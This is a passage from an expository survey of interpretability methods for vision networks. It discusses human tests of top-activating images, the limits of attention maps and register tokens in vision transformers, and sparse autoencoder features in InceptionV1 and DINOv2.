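
Workers gave the correct answer about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were photographs. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to understand, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Feature visualizations were less helpful than photographs wherever the researchers tested both. They did not test visualizations on vision transformers because the existing method added so much noise to the images that it amounted to a random search.

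The more important result for top-activating images came from a harder version of the task, which used two of the models. The example images stayed the same, but the photographs to choose between had less extreme activations. In the mildest change, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. It ranked about 12,800th out of 1.28 million, so it still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of the photographs did. But accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were visualizations. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

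One explanation is that a unit responds to different things in photographs that produce less extreme activations. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this in the distribution of activations, but found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. They took this to mean that the unit probably behaves similarly across the whole range.

But a smooth distribution can hide a mixture of causes. The distribution for 3b:379 doesn't show how greatly the share of clear curves changes with activation. Human error could also explain part of the drop more simply, because faint or partial curves are harder to see and people would make more mistakes even if curves were the only cause. Labelling photographs from every level of activation, as the OpenAI team did for the curve neuron, can help to separate the two explanations.

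Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in these experiments would cost about 25,000 dollars. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann and other colleagues replaced the participants with a program that judges the similarity of images, and used it to score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models.

Automated scores have since become more varied. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes one score for "clarity", or how easily a person can see the common theme in a feature's example images, and another for whether those images contain several distinct themes. It compares these scores with human judgements. Nine images of strawberries would have a clear theme whether the feature detected red or seeds, so a high clarity score is weak evidence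 of which property activates the feature.

A prediction test is stricter because a wrong description can fail it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure for language models, in which one model writes a description of a feature from its activations and a second step scores the description by how well it supports predictions. The same procedure would work for images, but it could distinguish a feature for red from a feature for seeds only if the test included red objects without seeds and non-red objects with seeds.

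### Which part of the photograph matters

To find out whether people can tell a cause from a correlate, an experiment has to change the photograph. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) did this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and covered part of each with a plain square 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. For a unit that detects dogs' eyes, the right choice would be the copy with the eyes visible.

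The experiment involved 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. Each worker saw either no examples or one of four kinds: photographs, feature visualizations, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch.

Workers were right 60% of the time without examples and 66% to 68% of the time with them, whichever kind they saw. The utility of the examples was therefore only six to eight percentage points, compared with 30 or 40 in the earlier experiment. The two researchers, who knew the task well, did only one to six points better than the workers.

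Simple rules that ignored the unit came close to the same accuracy. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied part of the picture. People who had seen a unit's top images were only a few points better than these rules at finding the important region.

This is good evidence that top images are a poor guide to what causes a unit to activate, but the task may have been unsuitable for some units. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged a unit's activation over the whole image. If a unit responds to a texture that fills the picture, a square hides about as much of it in one place as in another, so the question has no clear answer. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares' effects differed more, and it varied greatly between units. One of the easiest units seemed to respond to yellow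 and black together, which suggests that people can do well when the property is a colour pattern in only part of the picture.

### Feature visualization as evidence

In the 2021 experiment, feature visualizations helped no more than ordinary photographs. This is especially disappointing because their main advantage is supposed to be that they leave out correlates. If only the seeds mattered to the strawberry unit, its visualization would show seeds without red.

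A program that only maximizes a unit's activation tends to produce noise, so researchers add rules that favour smooth, natural or varied images. These rules also affect the result. Gale and colleagues used a second network, an image generator, to produce the picture. The program adjusts the generator's input until the picture both activates the unit and looks realistic. If the picture shows a lighthouse, parts of it may be there because the generator makes realistic scenes, not because the unit responds to them.

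*Don't Trust Your Eyes* (Geirhos et al., 2023) found that ordinary networks process feature visualizations very differently from photographs. A visualization may therefore activate a unit strongly without showing what activates it in practice. Visualizations can also be actively misleading, so their appearance alone cannot establish what a unit does.

Top-activating images are still useful for suggesting a hypothesis that drawings can then test, as with InceptionV1's curve neurons. Visualizations can also help when a photograph leaves two possibilities open. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) describe a feature that was active on a region with both a cougar and some wires. When they altered the photograph to increase the activation, the changes suggested that the feature was responding to the wires. Their network was trained to resist tiny changes in the pixels, which tends to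 make such alterations easier to interpret. In the experiment on nine models, a ResNet-50 trained this way also had more helpful visualizations than a standard one, though photographs were still more helpful.

### Measures of selectivity that disagree

Gale and colleagues compared the share of top-activating images that fit a name with several other measures of selectivity, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. They measured selectivity only for ImageNet's object categories.

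One earlier definition counts a unit as an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 photographs show the same object. Unit 1199 in AlexNet's sixth layer easily passes, since 59 of its top 60 photographs show monarch butterflies. Another common measure compares average activations:

selectivity = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)

Here *μ*₁ is the average activation for photographs in the category and *μ*₂ the average for all others. The unit scores 0.92, so its average activation is 24 times as high for monarchs as for other photographs. On both measures it looks like a monarch detector.

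The full range of activations gives a different picture:

| Question about unit 1199 | Result |
|---|---|
| What share of the top 60 photographs show monarchs? | 98% |
| How does average activation compare, on a scale up to 1? | 0.92 |
| What share of the 1,241 monarch photographs are in the top 60? | 5% |
| What share of monarch photographs do not activate the unit at all? | 5.8% |
| At the threshold that best separates monarchs, what share of the photographs above it show something else? | Over 99% |

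The last figure is so high because monarchs are rare. They make up 0.17% of the photographs, so if a tenth of the others pass the threshold, the result includes about 72,000 wrong photographs and at most 1,241 right ones. The average-based score doesn't reflect this because the unit's activation is exactly zero for more than 80% of all photographs, which keeps *μ*₂ low even though tens of thousands of other photographs activate the unit.

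A stricter threshold removes the false alarms but misses most monarchs. For the best unit in the comparison, at least one photograph of something else produced a stronger activation than 92% of the monarch photographs did. Gale and colleagues also looked at the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three other networks. Each had buses in fewer than 75% of its top photographs, and one had no buses in them.

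Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they admit that this depends partly on how strictly "object detector" is defined. The units could still detect primitives, since a unit that detects a primitive should respond to many categories and would therefore fail as a detector of any one object. They suggest that unit 1199 responds to some unknown features that are more common in monarch butterflies than elsewhere. Orange patches with black veins are an obvious candidate, but testing this would require changing the colours and the pattern separately.

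### Images that suppress a neuron

Top images also don't show what lowers a neuron's activity. Gondur and colleagues trained computer models to predict the responses of individual V4 neurons in a macaque, then used the models to search 500,000 photographs for the ten that should excite each neuron most and the ten that should suppress it most.

The predictions largely held when the animal saw these photographs. For the median neuron, the typical response to an exciting photograph was higher than 98.5% of the responses to random photographs, and the typical response to a suppressing one was higher than only 5.5%. The suppressing photographs lowered activity below its level for a blank grey screen. Many of them contained colours and patterns as vivid as those in the exciting photographs.

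Artificial units often look different from biological neurons because many networks replace negative totals with zero. Gondur and colleagues measured the skewness of the responses, which is near 0 when strong responses extend in both directions and around 2 or more when they extend in only one. The median was 0.87 for V4 neurons, 2.06 for a middle layer of ResNet-50 and 4.43 for a late layer. Suppression may still occur before negative totals are set to zero, as it does in the curve neuron.

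Gondur and colleagues tested whether suppressing images help people predict a unit's response. Participants chose which of two photographs would produce the larger response and got feedback after each answer. For ten model V4 neurons, they did best after seeing both exciting and suppressing images, and seeing only exciting images was no better than seeing none. For ten ResNet-50 units, exciting images alone worked as well as both kinds.

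The suppressing images still contain information about ResNet-50. When Gondur and colleagues trained a small network to imitate its units, the network learned more from a mixture of exciting and suppressing images than from exciting images alone. The suppressing images may show what a unit ignores, even if people find no common theme in them. In the experiments on InceptionV1, people also tended to do better when they saw the least activating images. The task may have made these images more useful, because one of the two photographs always came from the bottom of the unit's range and participants could match it to them directly.

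### Why one category makes the check easier

Singla and Feizi provide the most favourable evidence for generalizing from a few top images. They looked for features that respond to things that often accompany an object but are not part of it, such as the water around a duck. For each of 232 ImageNet categories, they took the five features in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 that contributed most to predicting that category. Workers looked at five top images per feature, with the active regions highlighted, and judged whether the feature responded to the main object or to something else. For 160 of the 1,160 features, most workers said it responded to something else.

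Singla and Feizi ran a second study to test whether these judgements held for more photographs. For each of the 160 features, they collected the 65 photographs of the category that activated it most. Five workers then compared the top five of these with the bottom five and said whether the highlighted regions showed the same visual attribute. For 152 features (95%), the majority said they did.

This result supports Singla and Feizi's use of it to find many photographs of ducks with water from only a few examples. It is less informative about weak activations, because the "lowest" photographs were only the lowest of the 65 highest, out of about 1,300 training photographs in a category. All ten photographs therefore came from the top 5%. The highlighted regions also helped workers, who did not have to guess which of several shared properties to compare.

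Using images from only one category removes much of the variety that could prove a description wrong. Suppose a feature responds to both cat faces and car bonnets. If all the photographs are of tabby cats, the 65 that activate it most will probably all show cat faces, and workers will correctly say that they share an attribute. The bonnets would appear only in photographs of cars. A feature that responds to any bluish, rippled surface may look like a water detector in photographs of ducks, because ducks seldom sit on rippled blue cloth.

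Workers are also likely to agree when the photographs share a category, whatever the feature responds to. Photographs of the same kind of duck tend to have similar colours, shapes and backgrounds, so even randomly chosen ones might often seem to show the same attribute. Asking workers about random photographs from the category, with the same kind of highlighting, would show how much of the 95% comes from this resemblance. To test a feature's meaning more generally, workers would need to compare photographs from different categories that activate it equally strongly.

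## Attention maps: showing where a feature is, not what it is

A photograph that activates a feature has many properties, and a map of where the feature is active narrows down which of them it could be responding to. For vision transformers, researchers most often show an attention map, which displays the weight one token places on each patch of the picture. This map doesn't directly show what the model uses, because any one place in a picture has a colour, a texture and a shape, and in many models some of the highest weights fall on empty background.

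### From query and key to map

Besides its patch tokens, a vision transformer usually has a class token, which belongs to no patch and ends up as a description of the whole picture. In each layer, the model multiplies the class token by a matrix of learned weights to get a list of numbers called the query, *q*. It multiplies each patch token by a second matrix to get the patch's key, *k*, and by a third to get its value, *v*. The attention weight of patch *i* is

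*a*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) / [exp(*q*·*k*₁ / √*d*) + … + exp(*q*·*k*ₙ / √*d*)]

where *q*·*k*ᵢ is the sum of the products of matching entries and *d* is the number of entries. This formula, called a softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to 1. The layer then adds *a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ to the class token, after one more multiplication.

The table shows this calculation for a picture of four patches, with *q* = (2, 1, 0, 1) and *d* = 4. It omits the class token's weight on itself.

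| Patch | Key | *q*·*k* | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red checked shirt | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.76 |
| Face | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| Hand | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| Wall | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

The attention map is the last column, drawn as a picture with the shirt bright and the wall dark. It has only one cell per patch, so if the checks on the shirt are smaller than a patch, the map cannot show whether the weight comes from their corners or their colour.

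The map does not show the values. Suppose the shirt's value has length 0.1 and the face's has length 3. The shirt then contributes 0.76 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08 to the result and the face contributes 0.10 × 3 = 0.30, about four times as much, although the face looks much darker on the map.

Each layer also has several heads, which run in parallel and compute separate sets of weights using their own matrices. The survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) describes the common practice of averaging the map over all heads. If one of six heads gives the shirt a weight of 0.90 and the other five give it 0.02 each, the average is 0.17, which hides how strongly that one head depends on the shirt.

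### Three kinds of map with one name

Papers also use "attention map" for pictures that involve no attention weights. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, for example, apply it to the output of Grad-CAM, a method that works on ordinary convolutional networks. Grad-CAM starts from the activation maps *A*₁ to *A*ₙ of a layer's units and from one category. For each unit, it calculates how much the category's score would rise if the unit's activation rose slightly, and averages this over all positions to get a factor α. The map is

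max(0, α₁*A*₁ + α₂*A*₂ + … + αₙ*A*ₙ)

Suppose a unit for red has an activation of 3 on the shirt and a unit for grids has an activation of 2. If the factors for "pyjamas" are 0.1 and 0.5, the map's value on the shirt is 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, mostly because of the grid. If the factors for "fire engine" are 0.6 and −0.4, the value is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, entirely because of the red. Both maps are bright on the shirt, but neither shows which unit caused the brightness.

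| Map | What it displays | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Activation map | The value of one feature at each position | Whether the output depends on the feature |
| Attention map | The weight that one token gives each patch | The information that the patch's value carries |
| Grad-CAM | All units' activations, weighted by their effect on one category | Which unit, and so which property, had the effect |

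A caption that says only "attention" therefore doesn't tell the reader which of these limits applies.

### The object outlines in DINO's maps

Much of the interest in attention maps comes from DINO, a method for training vision transformers without labels, described by Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. DINO makes several crops of a photograph and randomly changes their colour and sharpness. Two copies of the network process the crops, and training adjusts the first copy so that its output for one crop matches the second copy's output for a different crop. The second copy's weights are a running average of the first's.

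In the trained network, the class token's attention in the last layer often follows the outline of an object. To measure this, Caron and colleagues turned each attention map into a mask by keeping the patches with the highest weights until they held 60% of the total attention. An appendix gives the same scores for a threshold of 80%, so one of the two figures is presumably an error. In the four-patch example, a 60% mask contains only the shirt, while an 80% mask also includes the face or the hand. They compared the masks with hand-drawn outlines of objects, using the same intersection over union as Network Dissection. The table gives the scores as percentages for a small transformer with two patch sizes.

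| Patch width | Random weights | Trained with labels | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| 8 pixels | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

If a mask and an object have the same area, a score of 45.9 means that the mask covers about 63% of the object, and a score of 22.0 means about 36%. DINO's maps are much better than chance but far from exact. Caron and colleagues used the best head of each model, so every score is probably somewhat higher than a typical head's.

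The small crops, which make the network match a fragment of an object to a view of the whole, seem to contribute little to the score. Training without them lowered it only from 45.9 to 45.1. Two other methods that train without labels, MoCo-v2 and SwAV, scored 46.3 and 46.8.

Transformers trained with labels can recognise objects well even when their attention maps score poorly. With 16-pixel patches, such a network classified 79.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 77.0% for a simple classifier trained on DINO's features. The patch tokens of these networks also contain information about where objects are. When Caron and colleagues tracked objects through videos by matching patch tokens between frames, the network trained with labels on 8-pixel patches scored 66.0 and DINO 69.9, although the first network's attention map was hardly better than a random network's.

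The choice of layer matters too. *Teaching Matters* (2022) repeats the comparison at every layer, with outlines from another dataset. In late layers, the maps of the supervised model and CLIP are much worse than those of self-supervised models, but the gap is smaller in early and middle layers. In CLIP's final layer, averaging the patch tokens' attention instead of using the class token's greatly improves the overlap.

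All of these scores concern objects. A map that follows a parrot's outline could come from a model that responds to parrots, feathers, vivid colour or whatever stands out from the background. DINO's training changes colours at random, which should discourage reliance on colour, but the map doesn't show whether it does.

### High attention on empty background

DINOv2, the successor to DINO, performs better on many tasks but has worse attention maps. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues noticed this in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) when they tried DINOv2 with LOST, which uses a transformer's features to find objects without labels. DINOv2 did no better than networks trained with labels. Its attention maps had isolated bright spots on plain background, as did those of OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DeiT-III (which is trained with labels).

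The spots in the largest DINOv2 model coincided with tokens that had unusually large norms. A token's norm is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Most tokens had norms below 100, but 2.4% were above 150. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They were mainly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as sky or wall.

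Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what information the outliers contained. The classifiers located an ordinary token's patch correctly 41.7% of the time and an outlier's 22.8% of the time, and they reconstructed the pixels of outlier patches less accurately. However, the outliers contained more information about the picture as a whole than ordinary tokens did.

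| What the classifier had to name | From an ordinary token | From an outlier | From the class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Word for a texture | 63.1% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

The texture photographs come from the Describable Textures Dataset, which also supplied Network Dissection's texture labels. A single outlier token was almost as informative about the texture word as the class token. The token at a patch of sky behind an aircraft may mostly contain information about the aircraft, so someone who saw high attention there might wrongly conclude that the model uses the blue of the sky. Any feature computed from such a token, including a sparse autoencoder feature, can be active far from the part of the image that caused it.

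Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models learn to reuse the tokens of uninformative patches as working memory. They added a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and are discarded at the end. One register removed the visible spots. Four registers increased the computation by less than 2%. On one dataset, they raised the share of photographs in which LOST found an object correctly from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III. The original DINO had reached 61.9% without registers.

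The registers hardly changed the models' accuracy on ImageNet. DeiT-III scored 84.7% with and without them, and DINOv2 rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. Two models can therefore be equally accurate and have very different maps, so a clean map is not evidence that one model relies on the object more than the other does.

OpenCLIP was an exception, since LOST did slightly worse on it with registers (37.1%) than without (38.8%). Darcet and colleagues found that OpenCLIP's spots were clear in the keys and queries but absent from the values, which LOST used for this model. So in a real model, as in the four-patch example, a high weight need not mean a large contribution. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no patch contains anything useful to it, and weight placed on a patch with a small value has little effect on the output.

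### Moving the bright spots

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the origin of the outliers in a 12-layer version of OpenCLIP. The outliers appeared after the MLP of one layer, and the class token then attended strongly to them. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active at the outlier positions. These neurons determine which tokens become outliers, and they do not appear to respond to any colour, shape or texture.

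To test this, Jiang and colleagues took each such neuron's highest activation, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier and the attention peak both moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange the peaks in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

They then moved the outliers into an added token that started as a row of zeros. This gave a model the benefit of registers without retraining. The maps became clean, and OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. But when they set the neurons to zero without giving the outliers another place, accuracy fell by about 20%. The model depends on the outliers, but they don't have to be on any particular part of the image, so the position of these peaks on the map has almost no meaning.

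Removing long tokens does not always clean up the attention map. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 experiments on more models and compared attention maps with maps of the tokens' norms. The two were nearly identical in the largest DINOv2 model, which Darcet and colleagues had analysed most closely. In the next smaller DINOv2 model they tested, a patch with an ordinary norm could dominate the attention map. They also found outliers in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, so model size alone does not explain them. They confirmed that outliers in the largest DINOv2 model favour uninformative areas, by a factor of about 2.5.

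Other recent work uses registers because they describe the whole picture. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses them to exchange information between several images of a scene. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) builds them from a trained model and uses them to help generate pictures. Registers keep the general content of a picture but have no stable link to individual patches, so *YARD* (2026) uses them to produce a deliberately vague version of the picture. This version helps to detect when an image-captioning model describes details that aren't in the picture.

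### Learned concepts with maps of their own

Some classifiers are meant to divide a picture into nameable pieces, each with its own map, without anyone labelling the pieces. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built one to recognise new categories from one to five photographs each, in *Compositional Few-Shot Recognition with Primitive Discovery and Enhancing*. They call every unit in the network's second-to-last layer a "primitive", mainly meaning a part of an object. The maps are activation maps, not attention maps.

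The training adds two goals to ordinary classification. The first is to work out the original order of four shuffled pieces of a photograph, which should reward the network for recognising parts. The second is to raise the activations of the five units that matter most for the correct category and lower the others. Each goal improved accuracy. On photographs of birds, with five new categories and one example of each, accuracy rose from 72.2% for the plain classifier to 80.1% with both goals and some smaller additions.

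Zou and colleagues also tested how many units are needed for accurate classification. Keeping only the 15 most active units preserved about 95% of the accuracy on new categories. For the categories in the training data, keeping only the five largest weights per category preserved full accuracy. This is good evidence that the network's decisions depend on a small number of units, and most studies of attention maps don't provide such evidence.

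The evidence for what the units mean is much weaker. Zou and colleagues show maps for seven units, which they name "abdomen", "hind leg", "long body", "chest", "horse hair", "semicircle" and "wheel". They say that not all units were easy to understand, that they show only the easy ones, and that they suggested the possible meanings themselves because they had no annotations. The seven are 1.4% of the layer's 512 units, and seven nameable maps could easily arise by chance, since almost any compact region of a dog photograph covers some part of the dog.

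The names are also more specific than the maps justify. Zou and colleagues explain a lion as having a chest like a dog's and "horse hair" like a hairy dog's. A unit that is active on a mane might respond to long hair, to brown, to fine parallel lines or to the area around a face. "Horse hair" and "semicircle" are the only names for a texture or a shape in our sense, and nobody tested whether changing the hair or the curve reduced the activation.

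Slot attention is a more elaborate way to give each piece a map. Its queries come from a fixed number of lists of numbers, called slots. The weights add up to 1 across the slots for each patch, rather than across the patches for each slot. If a patch has a score of 3 with one slot and 1 with another, its weights are e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88 and 0.12, so a patch that clearly belongs to one slot contributes little to the others. The program then updates each slot with a weighted average of the patches' values and repeats the process. It learns by reconstructing the picture's features from the slots, which requires no labels.

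Dedhia and Jha (2024), in *Neural Slot Interpreters*, use slots computed from DINO's features. The slots separate objects well, but Dedhia and Jha point out that they have no connection to concepts. A slot that covers an apple could stand for the fruit, the company or any round thing. They therefore train the slots to match annotations that list each object's category, material, shape and position. This method needs human annotations to give the slots meaning, even though the maps can come from unlabelled pictures.

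### Red, grid, cloth or person?

The four-patch example shows why better maps would not solve this problem. Suppose a feature's map covers exactly the red checked shirt in every photograph of the man who wears it. The feature may respond to red, to grids, to cloth or to a person's upper body. All four are at the same pixels, so even a perfect map fits them equally well. The map does rule out the wall, the lamp and the man's shoes, provided the highlighted area isn't one of the background peaks.

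Changing the picture would separate the four possibilities. The table shows what should happen to the feature's activation if it responds to just one of them.

| Change to the picture | Red | Grid | Cloth | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour the shirt blue, with the checks intact | Falls | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Make the shirt plain red | Stays | Falls | Stays | Stays |
| Hang the shirt on an empty chair | Stays | Stays | Stays | Falls |
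| Paint the red checks on a bare wall, with no shirt or person | Stays | Stays | Falls | Falls |

A feature that needs both red and a grid would fall in the first two rows. The recoloured checks should also keep their differences in brightness, or the grid would become fainter.

The experiment should record the activation rather than the attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on all the other patches. If a second checked shirt, also with a score of 3, replaces the wall in the example, the weight of the first shirt falls from 0.76 to 0.44, although that shirt has not changed. For an attention head, the score before the softmax is a better measure, but it may also change because the query depends on the picture.

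Zhao and colleagues applied a version of the last change to whole categories. For each category, a program searched one picture for a small set of pixels that would make a ResNet-50 name that category when pasted onto pictures of other things. Patterns that covered 5% of the picture were on average about 60% as effective as real photographs of the category. Since the patterns work on many backgrounds, the original surroundings cannot be the cause of the network's answer.

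To separate shape from colour, Zhao and colleagues also took the pixels from a plain white picture, so that only their arrangement could carry information. The program still found patterns, and the researchers conclude that shape plays an important role in what the network has learned. But white pixels can form only outlines and repeated marks, so the method could not have found a colour pattern even if the network relied on colour. Comparing shape with colour would require a matching search in which only the colours could vary.

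### Does the output depend on what the map highlights?

A map may mark the right place and still have little to do with the network's answer. One way to check is to give the network random weights and see whether the map changes. If it doesn't, the map reflects the photograph or the network's design rather than anything the network has learned. DINO's maps pass this check, since they overlap with objects about twice as much as a random network's do. The supervised network with 8-pixel patches scores only 1.9 points above the random one. This small gap doesn't show that their maps are similar, because two very different maps can overlap with an object equally badly. Comparing the trained and random maps directly would better test whether training had changed them.

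Another check is to remove the patches with the highest attention and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of other patches. Covering a patch with a grey square can mislead, because the square adds edges of its own. A transformer can avoid this by leaving out the patches' tokens, but the result depends on the layer at which they are left out. Covering a bright patch of sky in the photograph would probably do little, since the model could use another plain patch for the same purpose. Deleting the outlier token in a later layer would also delete the information it had gathered from the rest of the picture, so a large loss of accuracy would show that the token matters, but not that the sky does.

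There is a reasonable case for using attention as evidence. The weights are part of the model's calculation, unlike a picture that researchers construct afterwards, and changing them usually changes the result. The main objection is that different weights can give the same result. If the face and the hand in the example had identical values, a weight of 0.20 on the face and none on the hand would produce exactly the same output as 0.10 on each, but a different map. A defender can answer that the model did use 0.10 on each, even if other weights would have worked. That is a fair reply if the map is only meant to describe one step of the calculation. It is not enough if the map is meant to explain the answer, because the two maps would then give different explanations of the same answer.

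Jiang and colleagues' experiment shows that both sides can be partly right. Moving the attention peaks left the model's accuracy unchanged, so their original positions did not explain its success. But removing the outliers that caused the peaks harmed the model considerably, so the peaks were not just noise.

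## Sparse autoencoders: looking for primitives beyond single neurons

If the superposition hypothesis is right, a network stores many features as directions across units, and single neurons may be the wrong place to look for colours, shapes and textures. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to find such directions. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, called a dictionary. Training requires no labels, so researchers still have to find out what each direction responds to, and they face the same difficulties as with neurons.

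### Sparsity against reconstruction

Let *x* be the list of a layer's activations at one image position. A sparse autoencoder computes

*z* = max(0, *E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

where *d*₁ to *d*ₘ are the directions in the dictionary, *z*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, and *x̂* is the reconstruction of *x*. There are usually several times as many features as units. Training adjusts the directions, the weights *E* and the constants *b* and *c* to minimize

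loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activation, which pushes most features to zero. A newer design, TopK, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the *k* largest activations.

Suppose a position contains red, grid and fur in amounts of 3, 1 and 0.4, and the dictionary has a unit-length direction for each, all at right angles to one another. The loss is then lowest when each activation equals the true amount minus λ/2, or zero if that difference is negative.

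| Setting | Red | Grid | Fur | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| λ = 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.66 |
| λ = 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.41 |
| TopK with *k* = 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |

With λ = 1, the fur disappears from the description, although it is still present in the layer's activations. A feature's absence from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't compute it.

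The penalty also affects which directions the dictionary contains. If red and grids always occur together, each in an amount of 2, separate features for them have a total activation of 4. A single "red grid" feature, whose direction lies halfway between the two, gives the same reconstruction with an activation of 2√2, or about 2.8. Training would favour the merged feature, even if later layers use red and grids for different purposes.

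*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) measured the trade-off on CLIP's representations of ImageNet photographs, using TopK dictionaries of 8,192 features. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 increased the share of variation the dictionary reproduced from 77.5% to 87.3%. But the average "monosemanticity score", which measures the similarity among images that activate the same feature, fell from 0.498 to 0.424.

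### Curves at the missing orientations

The ten curve neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1 don't cover every curve orientation. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on that layer and the four before it, sampling activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. For 3b, she used only the units with the largest window, where the curve neurons are concentrated, and gave the dictionary eight times as many features as units.

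Gorton tested the features on drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as the OpenAI team had done for the neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded most strongly to curves at several of the orientations for which no neuron existed. This result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what a set of photographs has in common.

For features without a suitable set of drawings, Gorton used feature visualizations and photographs. She divided each feature's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs at random from each, which guards against being misled by the top images alone. One second-layer feature appeared to detect a brightness gradient at every level of activation. The OpenAI team hadn't been able to categorise the neuron that contributed most to it. Another neuron, which responds to boundaries with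 fur on one side, appeared to split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

The most striking split was that of 3b:359, a "double curve" neuron, which the dictionary divided mainly into three features: one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the feature for both was a failure of the dictionary, so she trained two more dictionaries with higher penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose.

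We would expect this result if the neuron takes part in two separate features. However, the penalty itself also favours this result. When only one of the curves is present, a single feature that points exactly along the layer's activations has a lower total than a single-curve feature and a double-curve feature added together. The experiment supports the split, but it doesn't identify a correct value for the penalty. In the example of red and grids, a penalty merges two separate things.

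Gorton presents her results as examples. She thinks they represent a general trend but does not try to establish this systematically, so we can't use them to estimate what share of a dictionary's features people can interpret. She later found that restricting the dictionary to one group of units was a stronger assumption than she had thought. In a dictionary trained on all of 3b, even the features most concentrated in that group had only about 80% of their weight there.

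*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the work to the next five layers. In one of these layers, features that Bozoukov identified as colours drew largely on units whose window covers a single position, while features for parts of animals drew more on units with a wide window. This makes sense, because a colour, unlike a leg, is visible at a single point. But Bozoukov identified the features from photographs at various activation levels and from visualizations, and did not check the colour names by turning the photographs grey.

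### The features in a DINOv2 dictionary

Dictionaries for vision transformers are much larger. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained one with 32,000 features on a version of DINOv2 with registers, which represents each token as 768 numbers. With about eight features active per token, the dictionary reproduced over 88% of the variation in the activations.

They then looked for the features that matter most for three tasks: naming the object, outlining objects and estimating depth. For each task they used a readout that takes a weighted sum of the activations. Since the dictionary expresses the activations as a sum of features, a feature's average contribution to the readout is its average activation times a fixed weight. Several of the groups of features they describe are low-level.

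| Group | What the features seem to respond to | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Borders | Outlines of objects, such as ears, towers and spines | Activation maps on example photographs |
| Depth cues | Perspective lines, soft shadows, and changes between fine and coarse detail | Altered photographs |
| Position | The left, right, top or bottom of the picture | Activation by position over 1.4 million images |
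| Opposite pairs | Vertical and horizontal lines, or white and black shirts | Example photographs, and directions that are nearly opposite |
| Register-only | Lighting, motion blur and lens effects | Example photographs, and activity on registers alone |

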